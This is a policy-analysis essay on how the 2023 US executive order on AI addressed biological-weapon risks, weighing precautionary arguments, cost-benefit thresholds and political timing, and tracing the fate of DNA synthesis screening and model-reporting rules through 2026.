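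Reed described the President's concerns in similar terms. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reports that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, had heard cloned voices, and thought the government had acted too late on social media. He had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. The long article, published on the day of the signing, never mentions biological weapons. That omission should be discounted somewhat, because White House staff talking to reporters choose examples that voters will understand, and a deepfake is easier to explain than an order for synthetic DNA.

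At a cabinet meeting that summer, members experimented with ChatGPT, and one of them asked it to make a bioweapon. It couldn't, according to the same profile of Reed. This exercise was also uncontrolled, with one prompt and one result, so it would be as wrong to take reassurance from it as to take proof from the tubes. But it does show that the idea of using AI to make bioweapons had reached the cabinet. Ben Buchanan, then the White House's special adviser on AI and now an adviser to Anthropic, has since recalled that the administration was "very alert" to the biological risk and pointed to the order's long section on it, AlterNet reports. However, the concern he described could have had many sources.

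One source was the COVID-19 pandemic. It had led the government to spend more on defence against biological threats, and by the end of Biden's term as many as 30 people in the White House worked on biological security, according to former officials who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Biden had also signed an executive order on biotechnology in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Remarks by Dr. Liz Sherwood-Randall, Assistant to the President for Homeland Security*, Sherwood-Randall (2024) connected this order with the government's work on AI and biology. In a 2026 interview with Goldsmith, *Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall on Bioweapons in the Age of AI*, she said she began working on the problem when powerful gene editing arrived around 2014 and 2015. She thought the government had not done well in working out how to respond to it, and that ChatGPT then accelerated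 the danger.

The screening provision has the clearest origins. CSET lists several precursors: the health department's guidance, a 2015 Venter Institute assessment of it, a government research programme on the technical problems of screening, and practices that DNA companies had already adopted voluntarily. Officials who wanted a screening rule in 2023 could build on this earlier work, and an order on AI gave them the occasion.

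The companies' voluntary commitments explain much of the reporting requirement. In May 2023 the White House called in the heads of OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic and told them to return in a month with ideas for rules. By July they had promised independent red-teaming before they released new systems, and Buchanan told Washington AI Network (2024) that the order built on those promises. The commitments were partly connected to Casagrande's tests, because Anthropic had paid for the tests and Amodei, its chief executive, was at the May meeting, only weeks after the briefing with the box. The tests could therefore have influenced the order through the company and through Amodei's Senate testimony in July, even if officials had forgotten the briefing. RAND also helped draft the order.

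The British government's AI summit, held the same week, helps explain when Biden signed the order. Vice President Kamala Harris was about to attend, and the administration wanted to set out an American position while other governments were writing their own rules. The summit explains the order's content less well, although Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* records that Harris warned of "AI-formulated bioweapons" in a speech two days after the signing.

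If Casagrande had not brought the box, there would almost certainly still have been an executive order on AI, since Biden and Reed wanted one for reasons that had little to do with biology. *Biden Issues Executive Order on AI Safety* (Klare, 2023) presents it as a response to public anxiety after the release of ChatGPT. The order, or some other measure, would probably still have included a screening rule, but the order might have given biology less prominence and linked it to AI differently. It justifies its DNA provisions by stating that AI could substantially increase the risk of misuse. This is very close to the lesson of the box, which suggests some influence, but biosecurity researchers were making the same argument in print by June. On this evidence, the demonstrations probably raised the priority of a danger that officials already took seriously, and there is little reason to think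 they created the policy.

The evidence of an effect on Anthropic itself is firmer. One of its founders told Bloomberg that the company had changed its model to deal with weaknesses Casagrande's team had found.

### What Biden ordered

Most of the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), concerns other subjects, such as visas and watermarks. The main provisions relevant to biological weapons fall into four kinds.

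| Kind of measure | Provision | Who had to act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Report to the President on AI and weapons of mass destruction | Department of Homeland Security | 180 days |
| Gathering evidence | Contract for a study of AI and biosecurity by the National Academies | Department of Defense | 120 days |
| Gathering evidence | Benchmarks for testing harmful capabilities, including in biosecurity | Department of Commerce | 270 days |
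| Gathering evidence | Tools for testing whether models produce biological and other threats | Department of Energy | 270 days |
| Gathering evidence | Public consultation and report on open-weight models | Department of Commerce | 270 days |
| Requiring reports | Safety-test results and security measures for the largest models | AI companies, on Commerce's instructions | 90 days for Commerce to impose the duty |
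| Setting purchasing conditions | Framework for DNA synthesis screening | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | 180 days |
| Setting purchasing conditions | Federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that follow the framework | Agencies that fund life science | 180 days after the framework |
| Restricting models | None | | |

Five of the eight provisions were requests for evidence. The Homeland Security report had to cover how AI could help counter these threats as well as cause them, and recommend whether and how the government should regulate the models. Biden thus asked for advice on restrictions before imposing any. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, had to examine models trained on biological data, the risks of letting developers train on the government's pathogen data, and how AI could reduce biological risk.

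The instructions for these two studies do not call for a control group. CSET noticed this omission soon after the signing and asked what framework experts would use to compare the risk with and without AI tools. An official who knew how little the 2023 exercises could establish might have added a sentence explicitly requesting that comparison.

The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct industry for national defence. It covered "dual-use foundation models", which are large, general models that could seriously threaten security. The definition's examples include a model that substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to make or obtain biological weapons, which is close to a definition of uplift. But no one knew how to measure uplift reliably, so until Commerce devised something better, the duty depended on computing power. A company had to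 report a model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

The second threshold is a thousand times lower. A chatbot that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train would have been exempt from the duty, while a model of genetic sequences that took 2 × 10²³, or 250 times less computing, would have been subject to it. The order's strictest threshold therefore applied to biological design tools, which neither the class exercise nor the hackathon tested and which had nothing to do with the box. The results of those demonstrations cannot have persuaded officials to set it there.

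Companies had to disclose how they protected a model's weights and how the model performed in red-teaming. Until the government published its own testing guidance, they also had to include the results of any tests they had run on whether the model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire and use. A company that had run no such tests had no results to hand over. Buchanan described the order as making sure that companies were really doing safety tests, which fairly describes its purpose but is somewhat stronger than this interim wording.

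The DNA provisions had the most practical force, though less than they first seem to. The framework would only "encourage" DNA companies to screen, but researchers with federal money would have to use a company that followed it. CSET expected this to cover most biological research but pointed out that it would not affect a lone attacker without federal funding. The terrorist whom Casagrande's team had impersonated would therefore not be covered. The indirect effect could be larger, because a company that sets up screening to keep its university customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, though nothing in the order required it to.

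The order did not require anyone to get permission to train or release a model. Buchanan said of its effect on companies that "it doesn't limit what they can develop". Gopal and colleagues had wanted developers of open-weight models to be liable for catastrophes, but Biden asked for a public consultation on the models' benefits and risks. The order did require agencies to review their own data for anything that could help someone develop a weapon, but any resulting limits would apply to what the government published.

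Weak evidence of a danger can be a good reason to commission a study, but it makes a ban harder to justify. Of the measures in the table, only the reporting duty and the purchasing rule imposed requirements on people outside government, and the purchasing rule had a justification that did not depend on chatbots. The complaint that weak evidence drove the policy is therefore strongest against the reporting duty, which rested on the belief that large models might give dangerous help.

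### What agencies delivered in 2024

Agencies kept closely to the timetable. By the end of January, Reed was convening department heads to review the first three months of work, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden’s Landmark Executive Order* (2024). The screening framework followed at the end of April. The Department of Defense signed its contract with the National Academies, whose committee began meeting in June.

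The Homeland Security report became public that month, and GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat* describes its recommendations for consensus across agencies. Mary Ellen Callahan, the assistant secretary responsible, told Washington AI Network in July that AI had not yet made it easier to create a chemical or biological threat, but that her office wanted guardrails in place now instead of in five years, when the risk might be greater. Her staff had consulted every major developer of language models, as well as foreign allies, trade associations and academics, and she was less worried after the work than before it.

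This was the first official assessment that the order produced, and it was much calmer about the present danger than the briefing with the box. It deserves some weight because Congress had nearly let Callahan's office lapse while her staff were writing it, which gave the office a strong incentive to make the threat look large. But the companies her staff consulted had no published wet-lab comparison to offer, so "not yet" was an expert judgment rather than an experimental result, as the earlier alarm had been. Callahan still didn't consider the order a mistake, because she thought the best time to set standards was before the danger arrived. She preferred to give companies guidelines for testing their own models, and to consider new regulation only after identifying gaps in existing law.

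The missing comparison entered the policy discussion at a CSET webinar on 6 June 2024, where all three panellists stressed that studies of AI and biological risk should test what people can do both with and without the tools. They welcomed the screening rule but expected it to be hard to apply. Whether a DNA sequence is dangerous depends partly on its context, so it is hard to decide which sequences a company should flag. Panellist Sarah Carter said that companies also had very little guidance on which customers had a legitimate use for a flagged sequence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, was working with an industry and research consortium on technical standards for screening.

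The Commerce Department released guidance on red-teaming on 26 July, the next deadline, according to Inside Global Tech's *Federal Agencies Continue Implementation of AI Executive Order* (2024). By then the Energy Department had expanded its facilities for testing AI, according to Axios' *Biden administration hits AI executive order deadlines* (2024). Buchanan had said in June that the guidance would cover the tests a company should run to check that its system did not increase the risk of biological weapons. The Commerce Department planned to base its mandatory questions to companies on the guidance. The review of open-weight models ended with a recommendation to monitor them but not restrict them for now.

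In October, Biden issued the national security memorandum on AI that the order had called for. According to a summary by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), it provided for a roadmap for the scope, scale and priority of classified evaluations. The roadmap also had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for work on offensive weapons.

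## The case for precaution before controlled evidence

Mary Ellen Callahan, whose office wrote the Homeland Security report, wanted standards in place before AI made attacks easier, though she did not think it had yet. An official who takes this view can accept every criticism of the class exercise and the hackathon and still support acting early, because the argument depends mostly on what could happen during the wait for better evidence.

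### What waiting costs

The argument starts from the size of the possible harm. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, the RAND study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest that was unfinished when Biden signed the order, points to the damage COVID-19 did as a moderate pandemic. It also says that defence costs far more than attack, citing estimates that a university laboratory could recreate a dangerous virus for as little as $100,000, while a complex vaccine against it could cost more than $1 billion.

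Good experiments also take time. RAND's teams had seven weeks to write their plans with models from the summer of 2023, and the results came out early the next year. Laboratory work is slower. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) describes an evaluation at Los Alamos National Laboratory of how OpenAI's GPT-4o could help people with standard tasks such as maintaining cells. It began in July 2024, more than eight months after the order. Companies release better models in the meantime, so a trial's results may describe a chatbot that many users have already abandoned, and an official who insists on controlled evidence about the current models may never get it.

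Finally, a developer who has published a model's weights cannot take them back. This is a strong reason to act quickly, but only for open-weight models. Claude and ChatGPT, the chatbots behind the box of test tubes, run on their companies' own servers. Even with open-weight models, a government that waits two years loses control only of the models that developers release in those two years. How much that matters depends on whether any of them proves dangerous, which officials did not know.

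### Acting while change is still easy

David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, described the general problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. His best-known statement of the problem, quoted by Evgeny Morozov in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Collingridge's own example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to alter how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted what they would do to the air. The pollution is now obvious, but cars are so widespread that change is difficult.

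Collingridge thought that predicting a new technology's effects was hopeless, so his response to this "dilemma of control" was to advise people to keep their options open and prefer decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and then fix it at little expense. This advice differs from a call to regulate early, which the dilemma can seem to support. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars often cite the dilemma without engaging much with the rest of his work.

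By that standard, releasing the weights of a poorly understood model is a bad decision, because nobody can reverse it. A large licensing system for AI developers also does poorly, since it might be hard to dismantle if the danger turned out to be imaginary. A screening rule based on an executive order does better, because researchers will soon complain if it delays their purchases, and a president can easily revoke it.

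Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, raises a serious objection to this advice. Keeping a decision easy to correct costs money, and nobody can tell how much to spend without some idea of how often mistakes will happen and how bad they will be. Someone in complete ignorance might as well choose at random. Collingridge's advice therefore depends on the forecasting he had rejected. Croy thinks that many technologies, perhaps most, fall somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. Chatbots in October 2023 seem to fit that description. Officials had no measurement of uplift, but Gryphon's comparison of versions showed how quickly the models' answers were improving, and COVID-19 had shown what a pandemic could do.

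### How much evidence is enough

Anyone who acts without certainty has to decide how much evidence is enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this depends on "how serious a mistake would be". Evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one is judging that the evidence is strong enough. A drug maker should be very sure that a medicine does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, while a belt buckle manufacturer can be much less sure that a batch has no defects.

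Rudner applied this to statistics too. The usual 5% threshold for significance is a convention about how often to risk a false alarm. An official who does nothing because there is no significant result has adopted that convention, perhaps without noticing, for a decision in which a missed danger could be much worse than a false alarm.

A false positive is a reported danger that does not exist, and a false negative is a real danger that someone misses. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, compares hospitals with courts. Emergency doctors accept many false positives to avoid sending home anyone who is having a heart attack, whereas courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Much of the 2023 dispute seems to be about which approach to follow. The biosecurity researchers reasoned like emergency doctors, while the defenders of open models wanted a standard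 of proof closer to a court's.

Douglas also shows that the choice between errors arises well before anyone makes policy. In a 1978 study, scientists gave rats dioxin, a toxic chemical, and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups examined the same slides and disagreed about how many rats had cancer. Counting doubtful cases as cancer, rather than leaving them out, made strict regulation more likely. Someone marking a chatbot's answers faces the same choice whenever an answer is mostly right.

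Douglas insists that values and evidence are different things, and precautionary arguments often confuse them. The harm an engineered pandemic would cause is a good reason to act on even a low probability of one, but it isn't evidence that one is likely. An official in 2023 could consistently have said that nobody knew whether chatbots helped attackers and that DNA synthesis companies should screen their orders anyway.

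Rudner and Douglas both object to the proposal that scientists should report only the probabilities and leave the rest to politicians. Rudner argued that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Douglas adds that policymakers rarely know enough to interpret raw data themselves. Both objections seem right, but they do not settle whether to act. An unnecessary restriction is also a mistake, and how serious it is depends on the restriction. Whether there was enough evidence in 2023 therefore depends on what the evidence was supposed to justify.

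### Weak and strong precaution

Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* contains a cautious version of this reasoning. Governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures to protect the environment. The principle did not oblige Biden to act on AI, but its logic is easy to apply to AI. It also requires that measures be worth their cost, a condition that enthusiasts tend to leave out.

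Other versions of the precautionary principle are stronger. In 1998, scientists, officials and activists meeting at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Participants in a European conference on the seas declared that if the worst case is serious enough, even a small doubt about safety should stop an activity. Under a rule like that, Meta would have had to prove that Llama 2 could not help anyone cause a pandemic, which nobody knew how to do.

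Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects strong precaution because it "leads in no direction at all". Requiring long trials of every new medicine protects patients from bad drugs, but other patients die waiting for good ones, so strong precaution forbids both approving a medicine quickly and delaying it. It would likewise forbid both releasing an AI model, which might help a terrorist, and restricting it, which might delay a vaccine. Sunstein thinks people overlook this problem because they notice the losses a new technology might cause more readily than the benefits they would miss without it.

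He accepts the weak version and suggests how to apply it. Weak evidence might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify making people disclose a risk, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. Biden's order, which called for many studies and placed no restrictions on models, largely fits this pattern. In its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), the European Commission similarly asks governments to keep precautionary measures proportionate and to compare the consequences of acting and not acting, and it accepts that doing nothing is sometimes the right answer.

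### The break-even probability

"Proportionate" is vague, but a simple rule makes it more precise. A precaution is worth taking when

p × L × r > C

where p is the yearly probability of the harm, L is the loss if it happens, r is the share of the risk that the precaution removes, and C is what the precaution costs each year. The break-even probability, above which the precaution is worth its cost, is therefore

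C ÷ (r × L)

Suppose a pandemic would cost $1 trillion and officials are considering two measures, each of which would remove 10% of the risk it addresses. A screening rule would cost $50 million a year, and a broad restriction on open-weight models would cost $10 billion a year, including the value of lost research and products. These figures are illustrative, and the table shows how the results change with different assumptions.

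| Measure | Loss of $1 trillion, 10% of risk removed | Loss of $10 trillion, 10% removed | Loss of $1 trillion, 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening rule, $50 million a year | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Restriction on models, $10 billion a year | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | Certainty |

Someone who thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a pandemic each year should support the screening rule and oppose the restriction. Assuming a loss ten times larger lowers both thresholds, but the restriction's threshold is still 200 times that of the screening rule. An official with weak evidence can therefore reasonably adopt the screening rule and reject the restriction.

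The comparison still overstates the case for restricting models, because restriction can prevent only the attacks that AI makes possible (the marginal risk), while screening also stops people who have never used a chatbot. If the yearly probability of a catastrophic attack without any help from AI is 1 in 1,000, the screening rule prevents an average of $100 million in losses a year, twice its cost, even if chatbots add no risk.

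The imaginary official from the earlier discussion of Bayes' rule can illustrate how much the missing control group mattered. The official started out 20% confident that chatbots give substantial help. Suppose such help would add 1 in 200 to the yearly probability of catastrophe, a deliberately alarming figure. The official should then put the added risk at 1 in 1,000. The class exercise raises that estimate to about 1 in 870, a positive controlled trial would raise it to 1 in 250, and a null result would lower it to 1 in 4,000. All of these are far below the 1 in 10 needed to justify the restriction. Screening is worth its cost in every case because of the risk that exists without AI. On these assumptions, no result from the class or the trial should have changed the decision on either measure.

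A controlled trial matters more for measures of intermediate cost. For example, a hypothetical requirement to test models and fix any problems found might cost $200 million a year and remove 10% of the risk that AI adds. Its break-even probability would be 1 in 500. The official's estimate would still be well below that after the class exercise, but a positive controlled trial would raise it enough to justify the requirement.

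If chatbots add no risk, waiting two years to adopt the screening rule would cost about $100 million on average, while keeping a needless restriction on models for two years would cost $20 billion.

The formula for the threshold doesn't depend on when someone does the calculation. If the costs and benefits are the same in 2026 as they were in 2023, only the estimate of p has changed. That estimate is the weakest part of the calculation, since nobody had a well-supported figure for p in 2023. But the rule requires only knowing whether p is above or below the threshold, and it is easier to judge whether a probability exceeds 1 in 2,000 than to estimate it exactly.

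### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

The rule's most obvious weakness is that L has no upper limit. Someone who thinks a pandemic could end civilisation might set the loss at $1,000 trillion, which lowers the break-even probability of the $10 billion restriction to 1 in 10,000. Adding three zeros to the loss lowers it to 1 in 10 million. Anyone unwilling to call the danger impossible would then have to support almost any restriction.

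Sunstein calls one version of this mistake probability neglect, in which people focus on how bad an outcome would be and forget to ask how likely it is. He thinks a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves very serious attention, but a huge investment against a one-in-a-billion chance makes no sense unless the harm would be truly catastrophic. That exception limits how much his rule helps here, because biosecurity researchers fear truly catastrophic harm.

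A better answer is that the same reasoning can also be used against restrictions. A restriction on AI models might, with some tiny probability, prevent the discovery that would have stopped a much worse natural pandemic. If officials count speculative chances of enormous losses on one side, they have to count them on the other, and then they can't use the calculation to choose a policy. They should therefore leave out probabilities that nobody can give a reason for. The argument for screening still holds, because it requires only a loss of $1 trillion and a chance above 1 in 2,000.

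Governments may still give more weight to a large risk than to a small one with the same average cost. Sunstein notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than face a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs only $19.80 on average. A government that shares their caution could reasonably pay somewhat more than the formula allows, but not hundreds of times more.

### The people whom precautions harm

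C in the formula has to include harm to people as well as money. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident, the Soviet authorities relocated 400,000 people, and Sunstein cites doubts that the move was justified on health grounds, given the anxiety, depression and suicides. Precautions can also push people towards something worse. An American environment official feared that strict limits on arsenic would make public water so expensive that some households would dig private wells with even more arsenic. A restriction on American open-weight models could similarly send users to foreign ones with weaker safeguards.

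The victims of a restriction on AI would be hard to identify, since nobody can name the patients a cancelled research project would have cured. One opponent of restrictions suggested in 2023 that if open models sped up cures for several cancers, even a hundred attacks like the 2001 anthrax attacks, which killed five people, might be worth accepting. That reasoning is fair for attacks of that size, but the people most worried about biological risks fear much larger ones, and a single pandemic could outweigh all the benefits in the comparison.

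One commenter on the forum post *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* thought the risk of bioterrorism was already unacceptably high and guessed that AI might raise it by 20%, which the commenter still considered an unacceptably large increase. Another accepted that open models add to the risk but thought restricting them would be disproportionate, much like restricting the internet because terrorists use it.

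Both can be right under the formula. If the risk without AI is 1 in 1,000 a year, a 20% increase adds 1 in 5,000. Removing a tenth of the added risk would be worth $20 million a year, far less than the $10 billion cost of the restriction. Screening would be worth $120 million, of which $100 million comes from reducing the existing risk. A modest increase in a serious risk is therefore mostly a reason to reduce the underlying risk.

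### Thirty-six attacks in fifty years

Sceptics can also point out that terrorists rarely use biological weapons. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which only 36 were biological. They print the share as 0.0001 percent, but it is about 0.017 percent. The biological attacks killed about nine people in total, an average of 0.25 per attack, and the median death toll was zero. Steph Batalis of CSET mentioned a lower count of a couple of dozen attacks, perhaps because researchers define an attack differently, but both counts are very small.

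In the formula, p is the yearly probability of a catastrophe, not the share of terrorist attacks that are biological, so it matters more that none of the 36 attacks caused a catastrophe. A constant yearly probability of 1 in 10 would have given about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of 50 years without a catastrophe, while 1 in 2,000 would have given about 97.5%. The record is therefore strong evidence that the risk before chatbots was well below the level that would justify the restriction, but it can hardly show whether the risk was above the threshold for screening.

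Past frequency is also a limited guide to the effects of a new technology. Traffic records from 1908 would not have helped estimate the pollution from cars half a century later. Mouton and colleagues attribute the failure of an attack by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo to its poor understanding of the organism it was using, and they describe the concern that AI could supply such knowledge. If ignorance kept the number of deaths so low, that number could rise quickly once everyone has an AI tutor.

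They also quote earlier research that gives a different reason, which is that having to hide from the police and work with limited means severely hampers terrorists' efforts to develop and deliver a weapon. A chatbot does little about either problem. How far the record still applies therefore depends on which obstacle mattered most, so the dispute over tacit knowledge matters here too. AI's novelty is a reason to be less confident in the old rate, but it does not justify any particular higher rate.

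### Rules that were meant to be temporary

One commenter in the same forum discussion agreed that a control group is vital for good science but thought the hackathon was still enough evidence for "temporary regulation" while researchers ran better tests. If such rules actually ended when the tests were reassuring, a mistaken precaution would last only a few years, which would satisfy Collingridge's advice.

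A critic of the same proposal replied that temporary rules would be much less worrying, but that regulation is rarely temporary. The critic argued that regulators are very cautious and that many campaigners wanted the computing thresholds for AI rules to fall over time. The original commenter then admitted expecting the rules to stay, because better tests would probably confirm the danger. That would hardly reassure someone who expects the tests not to confirm it. A promise to review a rule is more credible when the rule's supporters say in advance what result would make them give it up.

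The history of Biden's order partly supports each side. It lasted less than 15 months, so the fear of permanence was wrong about the order itself. But Trump revoked it a year before anyone had published the results of a wet-lab trial, so he cannot have done so because of the evidence the order's defenders were waiting for. Within four months, in May 2025, he ordered agencies to revise or replace the screening rules, and the stricter version followed in November 2026. A critic could call this the one-way movement that opponents had predicted, but it could also be that two administrations agreed an inexpensive rule was worth having.

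A sunset clause, under which a rule expires on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it, would answer part of the objection. It puts the burden on those who want to keep the rule, but the date may not match the pace of research. A two-year clause in Biden's order would have ended the rules in October 2025, a few months before Hong and colleagues published their trial. The European Commission describes a different approach in international trade law, which lets a government adopt certain health measures provisionally when the evidence is insufficient. Their duration depends on scientific progress rather than a fixed date, and the government must seek the missing information in the meantime.

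That avoids an arbitrary deadline, but a rule could last indefinitely if nobody did the research. The Commission therefore wants precautionary measures to make clear who is responsible for producing the evidence. Biden's order did this only in part, because the studies it commissioned did not have to include a control group.

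## Whether the political window justified haste

A government can adopt a provisional rule while it waits for evidence only if someone in power is willing to do so. Defenders of the 2023 measures can argue that this willingness was about to run out. If so, officials had to act on weak evidence or risk losing the chance to act at all.

### Kingdon's three streams

The standard account of political windows comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three mostly separate streams: the problems officials notice, the solutions specialists work out (often years before anyone wants them), and politics, including elections and the public mood. When the three meet, they open a policy window, a short period in which political attention makes a measure possible. Advocates then attach the solution they already have to whatever problem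 is worrying people. If they miss the window, they must wait for another.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) applies this account to DNA synthesis screening. It counts 3 federal actions between 2006 and 2018, and 18 since 2022. The count is crude because it gives a letter from one member of Congress the same weight as an executive order, but the dates are useful. Three of the 18 came before OpenAI released ChatGPT, including an October 2022 letter in which Representative Anna Eshoo urged the White House to address biosecurity risks from AI. Another three came in the summer of 2023, before Biden signed Executive Order 14110.

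By 2023, public concern, an available solution and political will were all in place. ChatGPT had made AI famous, and the pandemic was a recent memory. The solution had been around for years. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the idea of tying federal research money to screened DNA back to a government advisory board in 2006. Biden was also ready to use executive power, including the Defense Production Act.

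On Kingdon's account, the box of test tubes plausibly helped by drawing attention to a problem whose solution was ready. But earlier vivid demonstrations had eventually led to voluntary guidance and no binding rule. In 2002 scientists built a working virus from DNA they had bought, and one of them said they meant it as a warning about terrorism. In 2006 a Guardian journalist ordered a fragment of a dangerous virus's genome to show how lax the checks were. The political stream seems to have made the difference in 2023, which is another reason to doubt that the box was decisive.

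### The case for hurrying

On 30 October 2023, the next presidential election was about a year away. Hong and colleagues did not report the results of their wet-lab trial until 2026, so waiting for a trial like that meant leaving the decision to whoever won the election. Congress offered no obvious alternative. Members had introduced screening bills in July 2023, one of them bipartisan, but none became law.

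The choice depends on three probabilities. Let s₁ be the chance that a measure adopted now will last, s₂ the chance that a measure adopted later on better evidence will last, and w the chance that the window will still be open when that evidence arrives. Waiting is the better choice only if

w × s₂ > s₁

Suppose a hurried measure has a 50% chance of lasting and a well-supported one has an 80% chance. Waiting then makes sense only if w, the chance that the political window will still be open later, is above 62.5%. Few people in Washington could have been that confident a year before an election. This calculation leaves out the protection an early measure gives in the meantime, which favours acting, and the possibility that a failed first attempt makes a second one harder, which favours waiting.

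This argument is serious, but it justifies less than its supporters may think. Biden could have waited for the controlled desk studies from RAND and OpenAI, which came out within a few months of the order, and still had most of a year in office. The argument is needed mainly to justify requiring AI companies to report their safety tests, because the screening rule was probably worth its cost whatever a trial of chatbots might show. It also doesn't justify leaving control groups out of the commissioned studies, since asking for them would have taken no time.

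The opposing view is that measures adopted in a rush lack the support to last. A president can issue an executive order without persuading the other party, and a successor from that party can revoke it with a signature. Critics who say this often have two weaknesses in mind, thin evidence and a thin legal basis. These are separate problems, because an order based on excellent evidence could still be revoked the day the president who issued it left office.

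### What became of each measure

The measures under Executive Order 14110 fared very differently once Trump had revoked it in January 2025.

| 2023 measure | What became of it | Later federal action |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security report; review of open-weight models | Agencies finished both in 2024 | None required |
| Commerce Department's work on testing models | Continued after the revocation | The July 2025 AI Action Plan called for more biological testing |
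| Companies' reports on their largest models | Lapsed in January 2025 | A voluntary review from June 2026, aimed at hacking |
| Framework for DNA synthesis screening | In doubt from January 2025 | A stricter policy replaced it in November 2026 |
| Purchasing condition for federally funded researchers | Due in April 2025, in doubt by May | Returns in stages, in full by October 2027 |

The reporting duty is the clearest loss. Its nearest successor is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to *Five Things*, by the newsletter writer mattsbiodefense (2026), the order lets AI developers give the government 30 days to review a powerful new model before release. The review is voluntary and classified, and it focuses on cybersecurity and leaves out biology. The biosecurity accord that Trump and the companies reached that October was also voluntary. So in 2026 the federal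 government was again relying on companies to agree to what Biden had tried to require.

A controlled trial probably would not have saved the duty. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Trump's team returned to office intent on removing barriers to AI development, and began to change its approach in the spring of 2026, when new models proved able to break into computer networks. Neither shift had anything to do with a comparison between chatbots and search engines. This history gives no particular reason to expect that a strongly positive trial in 2024 would have won over enough Republicans to protect the duty, though it might have.

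Screening had broader support than the reporting duty. DNA companies had helped design the voluntary system and mostly supported turning it into law, and members of both parties had sponsored bills. Screening remained a goal after the change of president, although the rule did not survive. This fits the view that lasting measures need broad support, but there are only two binding measures to compare, and they differ in other ways. The reporting duty fell on the AI industry, which Trump wanted to deregulate, while screening fell on a different industry.

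### Eighteen months of uncertainty

The purchasing condition nearly worked. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, OSTP's framework had two stages. The first was due to take effect on 26 April 2025, and the second, which would have extended checks to shorter stretches of DNA, in October 2026. On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first date, Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research.

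Specialists disagree about whether the May order rescinded the framework. Epstein and colleagues write that it did. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* says the framework stayed in effect until its replacement appeared, though it also wrongly says that the May order revoked Order 14110. In its own notice, on ASPR's page, the government says only that agencies "will revise or replace" the framework, which sounds more like the second reading. In practice, the effect was closer to rescission. Epstein and colleagues heard from academic researchers who no longer knew which rules applied to them, and mattsbiodefense described screening in June 2026 as voluntary for the time being.

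Trump had given his officials 90 days to produce a new version. In July 2025, his AI Action Plan promised stricter screening requirements, a way for DNA companies to share data, and government testing of AI models for biological risk. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* called these proposals promising but mostly high-level, and pointed out that the administration also wanted to cut the budgets of the two bodies that would do much of the work. The deadline passed in August without a new policy.

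Lost expertise probably explains part of the delay. By August 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the White House biosecurity team had shrunk so much that at times nobody there worked on the subject full-time. Those who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance and a part-timer from RAND. A former White House expert told the newspaper that officials had "kneecapped themselves" in their ability to make policy with "staying power". Critics make nearly the same charge against Biden's haste, but this administration was more than a year late, and a slow process does not produce a durable rule if the people who could write one have left.

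The November 2026 replacement is stronger than the Biden administration's 2024 framework, which let sellers of DNA vouch for their own compliance. ARI argued in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that this allowed dangerous gaps. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now set the standards and test the screening systems, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. Sellers must keep records for eight years, up from three. NTI adds that the machines some laboratories use to print their own DNA will have to block any job that a verified system has not authorised. An institution can lose its federal funding for up to five years, even over one researcher's violation.

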